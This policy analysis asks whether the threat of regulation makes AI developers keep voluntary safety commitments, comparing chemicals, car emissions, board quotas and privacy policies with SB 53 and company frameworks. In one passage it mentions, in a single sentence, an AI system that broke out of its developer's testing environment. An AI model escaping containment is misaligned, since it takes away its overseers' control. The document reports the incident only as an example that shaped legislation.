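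Developers did not necessarily have more reason to keep their promises as AI legislation became more likely. The probability in Segerson and Miceli's model is the chance of a law if no agreement is reached, and reaching one removes the threat. The White House commitments did not assure AI developers that making an agreement would prevent legislation. If a law has a 90% chance of passing even when every company keeps its promises, a breach can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points, so a law that is almost certain to pass can deter breaches as little as one that is very unlikely to pass.

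Uncertainty can also have less predictable effects. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) adds an advocacy group that has to decide whether a campaign for a law is worth its cost. The industry can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that the group decides against it. If the group campaigns, lawmakers propose a mandatory standard, which may not pass.

When a law is unlikely to pass, the group has little to gain from a campaign, so a small offer from the industry will satisfy it. When a law is almost certain to pass, the industry has to offer nearly as much as the law would require, but this is still worthwhile because it would otherwise almost certainly have to meet the full standard. Between these extremes, satisfying the group is expensive and the industry has a fair chance of escaping regulation, so it may do nothing.

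In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the proposed law would require a cut of 0.5 units. If a campaign costs the group 0.02 on the same scale, their formulas imply that the industry will voluntarily cut 0.1 units when the law has a 5% chance of passing, nothing when it has a 50% chance, and 0.48 units when it is certain to pass. Greater uncertainty about the cost of the campaign can also raise or lower voluntary action. So the doubt that federal preemption creates about state laws does not necessarily weaken their deterrent effect. But the model treats the industry as a single decision-maker, so it assumes there is no free-riding.

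Companies can also influence the probability of a law directly, by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models this probability as depending on a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby to influence the legislature. In the model, a voluntary agreement that makes society better off still emerges, and it is more efficient than the law the legislature would have imposed.

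Lobbying nevertheless gives AI developers an alternative to keeping their promises. If a company can spend $1 million to make a law ten percentage points less likely, it may prefer that to spending $5 million on a safety test, even if skipping the test makes the law five points more likely. Lobbying can also make a law cheaper for the companies it covers. It has its own free-rider problem, since a defeated bill also benefits developers that spent nothing to defeat it. But companies can pay for lobbying through a trade association, which can't run their safety tests for them.

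Cooperation among the companies could make the threat more effective. In Millock and Salanié's model, firms that work together on something else can threaten to stop if one of them free-rides on the environmental agreement. AI developers have promised to share information about risks and could in principle exclude a company that broke its safety promises. This penalty would be immediate and would fall on the company responsible. However, Millock and Salanié warn that the same arrangement can help firms cooperate in harmful ways, such as fixing prices. Excluding a careless developer from information about risks could also make its models more dangerous.

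### When one lapse makes headlines

The best reply is that d may be much larger than 5%. The models of pollution agreements allow for industries with many similar firms, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. Journalists and watchdog groups follow those companies closely, and one serious lapse could persuade legislators that the whole industry is untrustworthy. If the lapse raised the probability of a law from 40% to 80%, the threat in the original example would outweigh a gain of nearly $14 million, and the $5 million breach would no longer be profitable.

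Each company also bears a larger share of the damage it causes when the industry is small. If the companies are identical, one that breaks its promise bears a sixth of the industry's cost when there are six companies and half when there are two.

Some evidence suggests that news about a single developer can influence lawmakers. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited in support of it an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to a release from Lori Trahan's office. The incident gave the bill's supporters a vivid example, but it cannot have been the reason for the bill, since Obernolte and Trahan had published their earlier draft in June.

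A developer can also cause such a shift without breaking a promise. Bullock describes a remarkable change in the policy debate after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI changed their statements and actions. If new capabilities can alarm officials this much, a company that keeps all its promises may still face a new law, so keeping them protects it less.

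The reply also assumes that other people find out about the breach. Suppose that a scandal would make a law 40 percentage points more likely, but when a manager skips a test, there is only a 10% chance that anyone outside the company discovers it or that it leads to visible harm. Then d is only 0.04, slightly below the 0.05 in the original example. The threat is therefore stronger against conspicuous breaches, such as missing a public deadline, than against private ones, such as shortening a test or leaving model weights poorly protected, even though private breaches can be at least as dangerous.

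The conspicuous lapses of 2025, Google's late model card and xAI's missed deadline, had little visible effect on legislation, but perhaps neither was serious enough to test whether broken promises lead to new laws. A breach that contributed to people's deaths could affect legislation far more, but the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and possibly criminal investigations would then give the company stronger reasons for caution than a future statute would.

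### Threatening a stricter law

Once a law has passed, lawmakers can threaten a harsher one, and this threat has some advantages over the first. Before September 2025, a developer could doubt that any state would enact a frontier safety law, but now three have done so. Lawmakers could also act faster, since they have working statutes to amend. In California, the framework duties took effect less than six months after Wiener added them to SB 53. At a 20% discount rate, a six-month delay lowers the present value of a cost by only about 9%.

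The potential cost is greater too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation of such an order could cost a company up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. Losing the use of its best model for even a few weeks could harm a developer far more than the penalties in SB 53. If the second law cost each company $500 million instead of $50 million, the threat in the original example would outweigh a gain of up to $17 million.

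The wording of federal preemption will affect which lawmakers can make such threats. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states could no longer respond to a broken promise with new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Developers would then have to worry mainly about Congress, which has so far struggled to pass any AI safety law. If Congress instead set only a minimum standard, California could still threaten to impose stricter rules.

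However, a harsher law would still be a shared cost. Every developer would face it, and each would ask how much its own conduct affected the outcome. Lawmakers have also given few signs that they would hold back if companies behaved well.

Lawmakers could make the threat more effective by announcing in advance which breaches would lead to which rules, and by applying the stricter rules only to the company that committed the breach. For instance, a state could require continuous outside monitoring of any developer found by an auditor to have ignored its own framework. The company would then bear the whole cost, and d would depend mainly on whether the auditor noticed the breach. But that would be an ordinary legal penalty, which a legislature would have to pass a law to create.

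## What happened in other industries threatened with regulation

Governments have threatened many industries with regulation, and some of the industries' responses have been measured. The threats usually changed some conduct, especially what outsiders could easily see or count. But companies tended to do less than they had promised or than the government had asked. European carmakers and Norwegian company boards changed much faster once a law penalized each company for its own failure to comply.

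### Toxic chemicals and environmental groups

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) studied seventeen toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. Factories had to report these releases from 1987, but no regulation limited them. Total releases still fell by 40%. If fear of regulation was part of the reason, factories should have released less in states where regulation was more likely.

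The economists used the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents as a substitute for the likelihood of a law, which can't be observed directly. A state with many members has people who dislike pollution and an organization ready to lobby against it. The average was 2.2, and states ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. For each state and year, the economists compared this number with the quantity of chemicals released per dollar of output in the seven industries responsible for most of the pollution. They controlled for population, income, land and water area, and the general trend over time.

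One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a reduction in releases equal to about 5% of the average state's figure, though this result was barely statistically significant. The general trend was larger, with releases falling by about 9% of that average every year regardless of membership.

Pollution could also affect membership, for example if people who care about the environment avoid dirty states. The economists therefore predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education and voting in the 1988 presidential election, and used the predictions in place of the real numbers. This doesn't fully isolate the threat of a law, because educated, environmentally minded residents may also be customers who avoid polluters or employees who complain to their managers. Investors also mattered. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that companies lost an average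 of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in 1989 when the government first published the figures.

In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to voluntarily cut releases of the same seventeen chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. It did not penalize companies that refused or failed. Releases of the seventeen fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals that factories had to report fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies took the program as a sign that regulation might follow. Releases of the seventeen may also have fallen faster because those chemicals were easier to replace. Critics accused the EPA of overstating the program's results.

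The study is modest evidence that companies respond to a threat of regulation even when nobody has made it explicit. It applies only loosely to AI, because two developers' tests for biological risk may not be comparable at all, whereas a pound of benzene is the same at every factory and the government published the totals.

### Whether a modest promise is enough to prevent a law

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, as in Lyon and Maxwell's later one, companies do just enough to head off a campaign for a law. Under certain conditions, citizens in the earlier model are better off than if they had fought for the law, because they get some of its benefit and avoid the cost of campaigning.

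In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

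These results partly support the deterrence argument, because people who might demand a law became less insistent when companies behaved well. They also suggest that the last company to hold out can significantly affect how likely a law is, because full participation was important.

But the experiments concerned joining a program, while the deterrence argument is about keeping a promise afterwards. If a modest program is enough to reduce demand for a law, a developer may gain most of the political benefit on the day it signs. It would then have a reason to make a promise but less reason to spend money keeping it, unless outsiders were likely to notice if it broke the promise.

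Real lawmakers also hear from lobbyists, journalists and watchdogs, who may tell them that a program is inadequate. Most of the leading American AI developers had signed the Seoul commitments by May 2024, and three states still passed laws. A widely accepted promise may therefore not be enough to prevent a law. This is consistent with the experiments, since demand for a law might have been even stronger without the commitments.

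### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a useful example of what companies do after they sign voluntary commitments. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that, except near the plants, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company therefore suffered for its rivals' accidents. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, considers this kind of shared harm common when self-regulation fails.

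The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all members to participate. The program resembled today's AI safety frameworks in several ways. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it left each company to set its own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had not expelled anyone by the time of the study.

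King and Lenox collected data on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each one was above or below that level. This let them compare a company in a dirty business, such as synthetic fibers, with others in the same business.

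The companies that participated in 1990 were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than others in their own lines of business. Over the next six years they improved no faster than companies outside the program, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the program did not help its members than that it made them worse.

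Toxicity-weighted releases across the industry did fall by nearly half. After 1990, companies outside the program cut pollution faster than before, while members continued at their previous rate. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have directed public attention toward the companies that had not joined. If so, joining the program relieved some of the pressure on members to cut pollution.

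Another possible explanation is that members reported their pollution more completely, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only toxic releases, so it would have missed any improvement in emergency planning or worker safety. And Responsible Care was a response to the fear of regulation in general rather than to one particular bill, so it is evidence about whether an unenforced promise works under that general fear.

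WasteWise, a program the EPA created in 1994, is a simpler example of the same problem. Businesses and other organizations set their own goals for reducing waste and agreed to report their progress every year. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, note that only about 20% of the partners reported in 1999. Partners could advertise their membership whether or not they reported, and the EPA had not removed any for failing to report. Filling in a form is a much smaller burden than delaying a new AI model, yet most partners did not do it.

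King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear power industry, where an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assessed the plants. It twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which conducted its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful. Nuclear plant owners had to worry about their own plants, while chemical companies had to worry mainly about their industry's reputation. King and Lenox therefore propose that effective self-regulation may need outsiders who know what each company is doing and can penalize it.

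Responsible Care now requires companies to have third-party audits, according to the *Responsible Care Overview* from the American Chemistry Council, the trade group's successor. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving the program. King also lists the threat of government regulation among the ways effective programs discipline their members.

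Responsible Care is the closest of these cases to the AI commitments of 2023 and 2024. In both, companies whose reputations were linked made promises, wrote much of the detail themselves and judged their own compliance. The main difference is the number of companies. About 130 of the chemical companies studied were in the program in 1990, and most were unknown to the public, while journalists can name every leading AI developer.

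### European carmakers and the 140-gram promise

A small industry can also miss its target, even when the government has announced that it will legislate. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars from 186 grams per kilometer in 1995 to 140 by 2008. Eleven carmakers supported the promise, including BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen.

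European carmakers struck an unusually explicit bargain. The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) includes their text, in which their association, ACEA, assumed that its promise would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or carbon dioxide emissions as long as they kept it. The White House commitments on AI gave developers no such assurance.

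The European Commission stated in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) that it intended to propose a law if ACEA, the carmakers' association, missed the 2008 target or did not make sufficient progress toward it. It would judge progress mainly by whether average emissions had fallen to between 165 and 170 grams per kilometre by 2003. It made an exception for failures caused by factors for which ACEA could not be held accountable.

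This threat had a date, a numerical target and an early checkpoint, but the target applied to the carmakers collectively. If a company that started at the average and sold a tenth of the cars had made no improvement, the group's average would have been less than 5 grams higher. The Commission did not threaten to treat that company any differently from one that had cut its emissions by a third.

The carmakers reached the range set for 2003 but missed the final target. The average new car sold in the European Union in 2008 emitted about 154 grams, according to official figures that also cover carmakers outside ACEA. That was 32 grams less than in 1995, or about 70% of the promised cut of 46 grams.

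In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, had already warned that the industry was not on track. The Commission proposed the limits that December. The carmakers evidently considered this law a cost, since ACEA objected that the proposal would not safeguard European competitiveness, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission proposes directive to require manufacturers to comply with target*.

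The European Union therefore passed the law it had threatened, but its official reason went beyond the carmakers' broken promise. In *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), lawmakers recorded that the industry had made progress toward 140 grams, but justified the law by the Union's own goal of 120 grams, which it would not reach by 2012 without further measures. Even if the carmakers had fully kept their 1998 promise, a gap of 20 grams would have remained, and the Commission might have legislated to close it.

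The law set a stricter average than the promise, 130 grams, but phased it in later, between 2012 and 2015. The first year for which a carmaker could owe money was 2012, more than thirteen years after the promise and about three years after the missed deadline.

The law gave every carmaker its own target based on the weight of its cars, which the promise had not done. A carmaker that exceeded its target had to pay a premium for that year, which grew with the excess. The European Union wanted the premium to reflect the cost of the technology, so that paying would not be an easy alternative to improving the cars. By contrast, California's maximum fine for breaking an AI safety framework is $1 million, however much the company saved by breaking it.

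According to a European Parliament summary of the proposal, carmakers could still choose to be judged together by forming a pool, which the law would treat as a single manufacturer. But a carmaker with low emissions would have no reason to let a dirtier rival join unless it received something in return, whereas under the voluntary promise the dirtier company had received that help for nothing.

Average emissions fell to about 127 grams in 2013, two years before the limit fully applied. They fell by more than 5 grams a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with about 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008. This comparison overstates the effect of the fines, because these are laboratory results and emissions on the road fell by less. Fuel prices, national car taxes and the financial crisis also influenced what people bought.

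The threat of a law probably influenced carmakers before 2009, but it is hard to know how much they would have improved without it, since more efficient cars also attracted buyers. The case is useful for AI because the group had only eleven companies, all large and closely watched, yet this was evidently not enough to prevent the shortfall. AI developers would be harder to hold to such a bargain because nobody has a measure of AI safety as simple as grams per kilometer.

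### Norway's quota for company boards

Norwegian legislators made a more credible threat by passing the law first and leaving companies a chance to prevent it from taking effect. In 2002, when the government proposed action, women held fewer than one in ten board seats at the country's public limited companies. In December 2003, parliament passed a rule that each sex must hold about 40% of the seats, with exact numbers for smaller boards. For privately owned companies, the rule would take effect only if they did not reach that level voluntarily by July 1, 2005.

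This was closer to an ultimatum to the companies than a promise by them. They knew the target and the deadline, and could read the law they would face. Unlike AI developers in 2024, they did not have to guess whether parliament could agree on a bill.

The proportion of women had risen by the deadline, but it was still below a fifth, far short of the target. The government brought the rule into force in January 2006 and gave existing companies until January 2008 to comply. A court could dissolve a company that did not. Women held about 40% of the seats soon after that second deadline, and no company was dissolved for breaking the rule.

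The two deadlines set the same target but had different consequences. Before July 2005, a company could escape the law by appointing more women only if most other companies did the same, but after January 2006 it could protect itself completely by changing its own board. The free-riding models would predict the faster change after 2006.

The severity of the penalty must also have mattered, since few directors would risk their company's dissolution to avoid appointing women. Companies had also had more time by 2008 to find candidates and hold board elections, so some of the later increase could have come from preparations that began before the first deadline. Even the early rise is ambiguous, because some companies may have appointed women to prepare for a law they thought was inevitable rather than to prevent it.

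The law required the most change from companies furthest from the quota and almost none from those whose boards were already balanced. Companies could also avoid the quota by ceasing to be public limited companies, and some changed their legal form during these years. AI developers can avoid a promise more easily, because the state laws allow them to rewrite their frameworks.

A legislature could copy the Norwegian method for AI by passing a stricter rule that takes effect on a set date unless developers meet a stated condition. This would work best for conditions that are easy to check, such as whether every developer has published a framework. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is much harder than counting the women on a board, and a vague condition could lead to disputes over whether the law had come into force.

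### Website privacy policies and California's 2003 law

American lawmakers dealt with a problem very similar to that of AI safety frameworks in the early years of the commercial internet. Websites were collecting personal information from visitors. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined about 1,400 sites and found that only 14% of those in its main sample of commercial sites disclosed anything about how they used this information. The industry said that it could regulate itself.

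That July the FTC's chairman told Congress that the government would need new powers unless the industry had effective self-regulation by the end of the year. The threat had a deadline but no numerical target. It was believable because in October Congress passed a law protecting children's information online.

Many websites responded by publishing some kind of privacy disclosure. A 1999 survey found one on about two-thirds of the sites it examined, and the FTC decided not to ask for a general law yet. By 2000 the share was 88%. The 1999 and 2000 surveys covered busier sites than the first survey did, so these figures overstate the increase, but it was still very large for two years.

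The content of the policies improved much less. The FTC had four standards: notice of what a site collected, choice about how the site used it, access to one's own data, and security. In 2000, only 20% of the sites that collected personal information at least partly met all four. A majority of the commissioners then asked Congress for a law. The following year a new chairman withdrew that request, and Congress did not pass a general privacy law.

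The threat of a federal law probably helped spread privacy policies, although customers and advertisers were also asking for them. IBM, then a large internet advertiser, announced in 1999 that it would stop advertising on sites without one, which penalized individual sites regardless of what Congress did.

California passed its Online Privacy Protection Act in 2003, when Congress had not acted. The law took effect in July 2004, about four years after the FTC had reported that self-regulation was insufficient. Any commercial website that collects personal information about Californians must post a privacy policy and follow it. The policy must list, among other things, the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties it may share that information with. The law does not require a site to collect less information or share it with fewer parties.

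SB 53 likewise makes a company publish its own promises and follow them. In both cases, California legislated after years of discussion in Washington, and the law applied to companies across the country because they all had users in the state.

Unlike SB 53, whose framework duties apply only to a few developers, the privacy law covers small websites as well as large companies. It is also more forgiving. A site that has posted no policy gets 30 days to post one after a warning. A site that fails to follow its policy violates the law only if it does so knowingly and willfully, or if it is negligent and the failure is material. SB 53 has no such condition for breaking a framework.

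The 2003 law imposed costs on every site that had to write a privacy policy, including those that had never misled anyone. These costs were very small for the many sites that already had a policy. Only violators faced penalties, but enforcement was slow. California's attorney general filed the first lawsuit under the act in December 2012, against Delta Air Lines, for offering a mobile app without a privacy policy. The courts dismissed the case because federal law limits how states can regulate airlines.

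This case suggests that the threat of regulation can quickly persuade companies to publish a document. It is weaker evidence that such a threat will make AI safety frameworks demanding. A journalist can easily check whether a policy exists, but needs inside information to find out whether the company follows it.

### Announcing the trigger in advance

The table compares the three laws. The delay runs from the date the shortfall was clear to the date an existing company first had to comply.

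| | European cars | Norwegian boards | US website privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies were supposed to do | Average 140 g/km by 2008 | About 40% of each sex by July 2005 | Effective self-regulation by the end of 1998 |
| What they had done before the law | About 154 g/km in 2008 | Women below a fifth of seats | 88% of sites had a disclosure in 2000; 20% partly met all four standards |
| Threat announced in advance? | Yes, with an exception for outside causes | Yes, in a law already passed | Yes, but with no numerical target |
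| Delay | About 3 years | About 2.5 years | About 4 years |
| Who paid under the law | Each carmaker above its own target | Each company that had to change its board | Every site had to post a policy; violators faced penalties |

A date and a target make a threat more useful because everyone can see whether the companies have failed. They also make it harder for lawmakers to legislate regardless of what the companies do. The Commission's bargain with the carmakers lasted nearly nine years before the Commission announced a law.

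However, how demanding the change was seems to have mattered at least as much as how clear the threat was. Norwegian companies knew most precisely what would happen to them, but they came nowhere near the target. American websites had a vague target and changed quickly, but posting a policy takes little effort or money.

In all three cases, the threat depended on what an industry did as a group, and individual companies faced penalties only with the law. Emissions then fell faster in Europe and boards changed quickly in Norway, which supports the idea that individual penalties are more effective than shared ones. A simpler explanation is that companies may take enacted laws more seriously than possible ones. These cases cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart, because the individual penalties were introduced by the laws themselves.

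These cases are also a biased sample because they all ended in laws, which leaves out the threats that worked. Maxwell and colleagues' research on chemicals partly avoids this problem because it covers releases that remained unregulated, and it finds a modest effect.

The Seoul commitments, like the carmakers' bargain, had a deadline and a task whose completion anyone could check, but they had no stated consequence for failure. A government repeating the exercise could publish a draft law alongside the promise and name the date it would introduce the law if companies broke the promise.

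## Whether the prospect of codification makes companies promise less

A developer that expects its promises to become law may keep them more carefully, as the deterrence argument predicts, or it may promise less. There is some evidence that developers promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for SB 53 and kept their more ambitious policies out of that document. But the clearest retreats of 2025 and 2026 were from promises to hold back a dangerous model, and competition explains those better than the law does.

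### Why a company might promise less

Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise a particular safety test in its framework. It estimates a 10% chance that it will miss the test in a given year, and a 20% chance that California would then sue and win the maximum penalty of $1 million. The promise therefore adds $20,000 a year to its expected costs. If the test costs millions, that amount will hardly affect whether the company runs it. But it can still lead the company to weaken the promise, because changing "will" to "may" in one sentence avoids the $20,000 and costs almost nothing.

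The company could also leave the promise out, or move it to a document that it believes the law doesn't cover. Moving the promise is the most attractive choice for a company that wants credit for its ambition, because the public can still read it.

This incentive can exist before any law does. Legislators found it easiest to require what companies had already promised, so a developer that dislikes a rule has a reason not to adopt it voluntarily. That does not seem to have stopped companies from making promises altogether. Companies signed the White House commitments even though binding rules had been announced as the next step, and more companies published safety frameworks in 2025 while the state bills were pending. The frameworks might have been more demanding without those bills, but nobody can observe the versions companies decided not to publish.

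### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

The two documents define catastrophe differently. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it means the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and that it deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. So the split has a reason besides avoiding liability.

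The table compares some of the commitments, using the July 2026 version of the voluntary policy and Anthropic's public description of the compliance framework.

| What Anthropic undertakes | Document | Enforceable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compliance framework | Yes |
| Protect model weights and respond to safety incidents as described | Compliance framework | Yes |
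| Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | Compliance framework | Unclear, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits it |
| Keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, or better ones | Voluntary policy | Probably not, unless the compliance framework repeats it |
| Publish a report on overall risk every three to six months | Voluntary policy | Probably not |
| Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads its rivals and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained | Voluntary policy | Probably not |
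| Secure weights against the strongest plausible attackers | Voluntary policy, as a recommendation to the industry | No, because Anthropic does not promise to do it alone |

The "probably not" answers assume that Anthropic can choose which document counts as its framework, but SB 53 doesn't settle whether it can. If an Attorney General tried to enforce the voluntary policy, Anthropic would point to the footnote and to the separate document it wrote to serve as its framework.

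Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways. Anthropic promises to publish any change to the policy by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 allows 30 days afterward. It also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, which California does not require. It publishes its regular risk reports, whereas the summaries that companies send the state about risks from internal use are confidential.

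Anthropic therefore continued to promise more than SB 53 requires, but it made the additional promises in a document where breaking them probably carries no fine.

### What the other developers did

OpenAI made a similar split on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It designated its new *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law and described the document as meeting "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that its older Preparedness Framework would still contain the practices that go beyond those requirements.

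The new document is less specific about dangerous models. OpenAI describes a top tier for biological weapons that resembles the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold, but leaves out that threshold's requirement for safeguards during development. The company promises to take "appropriate" measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above a level that OpenAI itself decides is acceptable. It says it "may" consult outside experts. Other passages would be easier to enforce, such as the statements that OpenAI encrypts model weights and logs access to them.

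In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI's separate, more general document could make similar accusations harder to prove, but OpenAI also wrote it to satisfy the European Union's code of practice, so it may have planned it anyway.

The separation may not fully protect OpenAI. In the compliance document, OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves deployments. An Attorney General could cite both passages as evidence that the older policy is still part of the framework.

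*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that considers separate compliance documents unnecessary, says Google appears not to have made this split. If so, the state can presumably hold Google to its main policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In April 2026 Google strengthened that policy by raising the recommended security for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also set new thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. This is evidence against the objection, since Google promised more in a document that California can probably enforce.

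Google's promise lets it treat weaker security as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. A court would have to enforce the promise with that exception, so Google's legal duty could shrink if its rivals became less careful.

It is less clear which documents Meta and xAI designated for SB 53. In December 2025, METR listed only the Frontier AI Framework for Meta and the Risk Management Framework for xAI. This is weak evidence that neither company had a second document, because METR also listed only the voluntary policy for Anthropic.

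### The promises that companies weakened

The most important revision was Anthropic's, on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, and that the new version no longer implies one.

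Anthropic also dropped its unilateral promise to protect future models from theft by hostile states, and now recommends that level of security for the whole industry. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks. It replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise to make such a case.

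Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they proved more effective and cost about the same.

The old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024, the company broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same threshold. Williams and Freund say this made all the commitments conditional in principle, but the exception was in a footnote and Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding.

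Other companies added similar exceptions in 2025. In February, Google began describing some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledged the change. In May, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, about a week before the company first had to meet it.

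The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold. Reviewers on the institute's panel called this a "moving goalpost".

### Competition or the law?

The companies mostly blame competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had a second reason, which was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

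A company that weakened a safety promise to avoid being sued would probably not admit it, so these explanations are only modest evidence. The dates are better evidence. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, about two weeks after Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had reduced the threat of a California law. Google and OpenAI added their exceptions before Senator Wiener first put framework duties into SB 53 in July 2025, although New York's bill was already pending when OpenAI did. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision, says he began pushing for it in February 2025.

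The order of Anthropic's two changes also suggests that SB 53 did not prompt it to remove its promise to pause. The company had published its compliance framework in December, so it already regarded the voluntary policy as outside the law. It had little legal reason to remove the promise two months later.

A skeptic could reply that Anthropic's lawyers may not have trusted the separation. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic deleted the promise, and deletion was the surest way to prevent an Attorney General from trying to enforce it. The law could therefore have been one of several motives, though nothing Anthropic has published indicates this.

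Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are harder to reconcile with a fear of codification. The company lists the safeguards it thinks every frontier developer should have, and writes that the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. The list gives legislators a draft of rules much stricter than SB 53, and a company worried mainly about its promises becoming law would be unlikely to publish it. Anthropic seems more worried about being the only company that follows a strict rule than about being subject to one.

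Other developers have taken a similar position. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support in 2026 for slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time.

The law explains the separate documents much better. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote theirs specifically to comply with it, and OpenAI worded its document carefully, as one would expect from a company that knows a state may sue over it. So SB 53 probably affected where companies put their promises and how they worded the enforceable ones, while competition did more to weaken the most burdensome promises.

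Some of the lost promises may not have been worth much. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it will not follow. But they argue that the old promise would have made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

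### What limits the retreat

SB 53 sets a minimum list of subjects that a framework must cover, so a company cannot respond by publishing an empty one. This seems to have made a difference at Anthropic. When it revised its voluntary policy in February, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyberattacks, but its compliance framework includes all of these. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

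But a longer framework can still be weak. The institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. These faults do not show that the law made companies' commitments vaguer, because researchers had already criticized the frameworks' wording in 2025.

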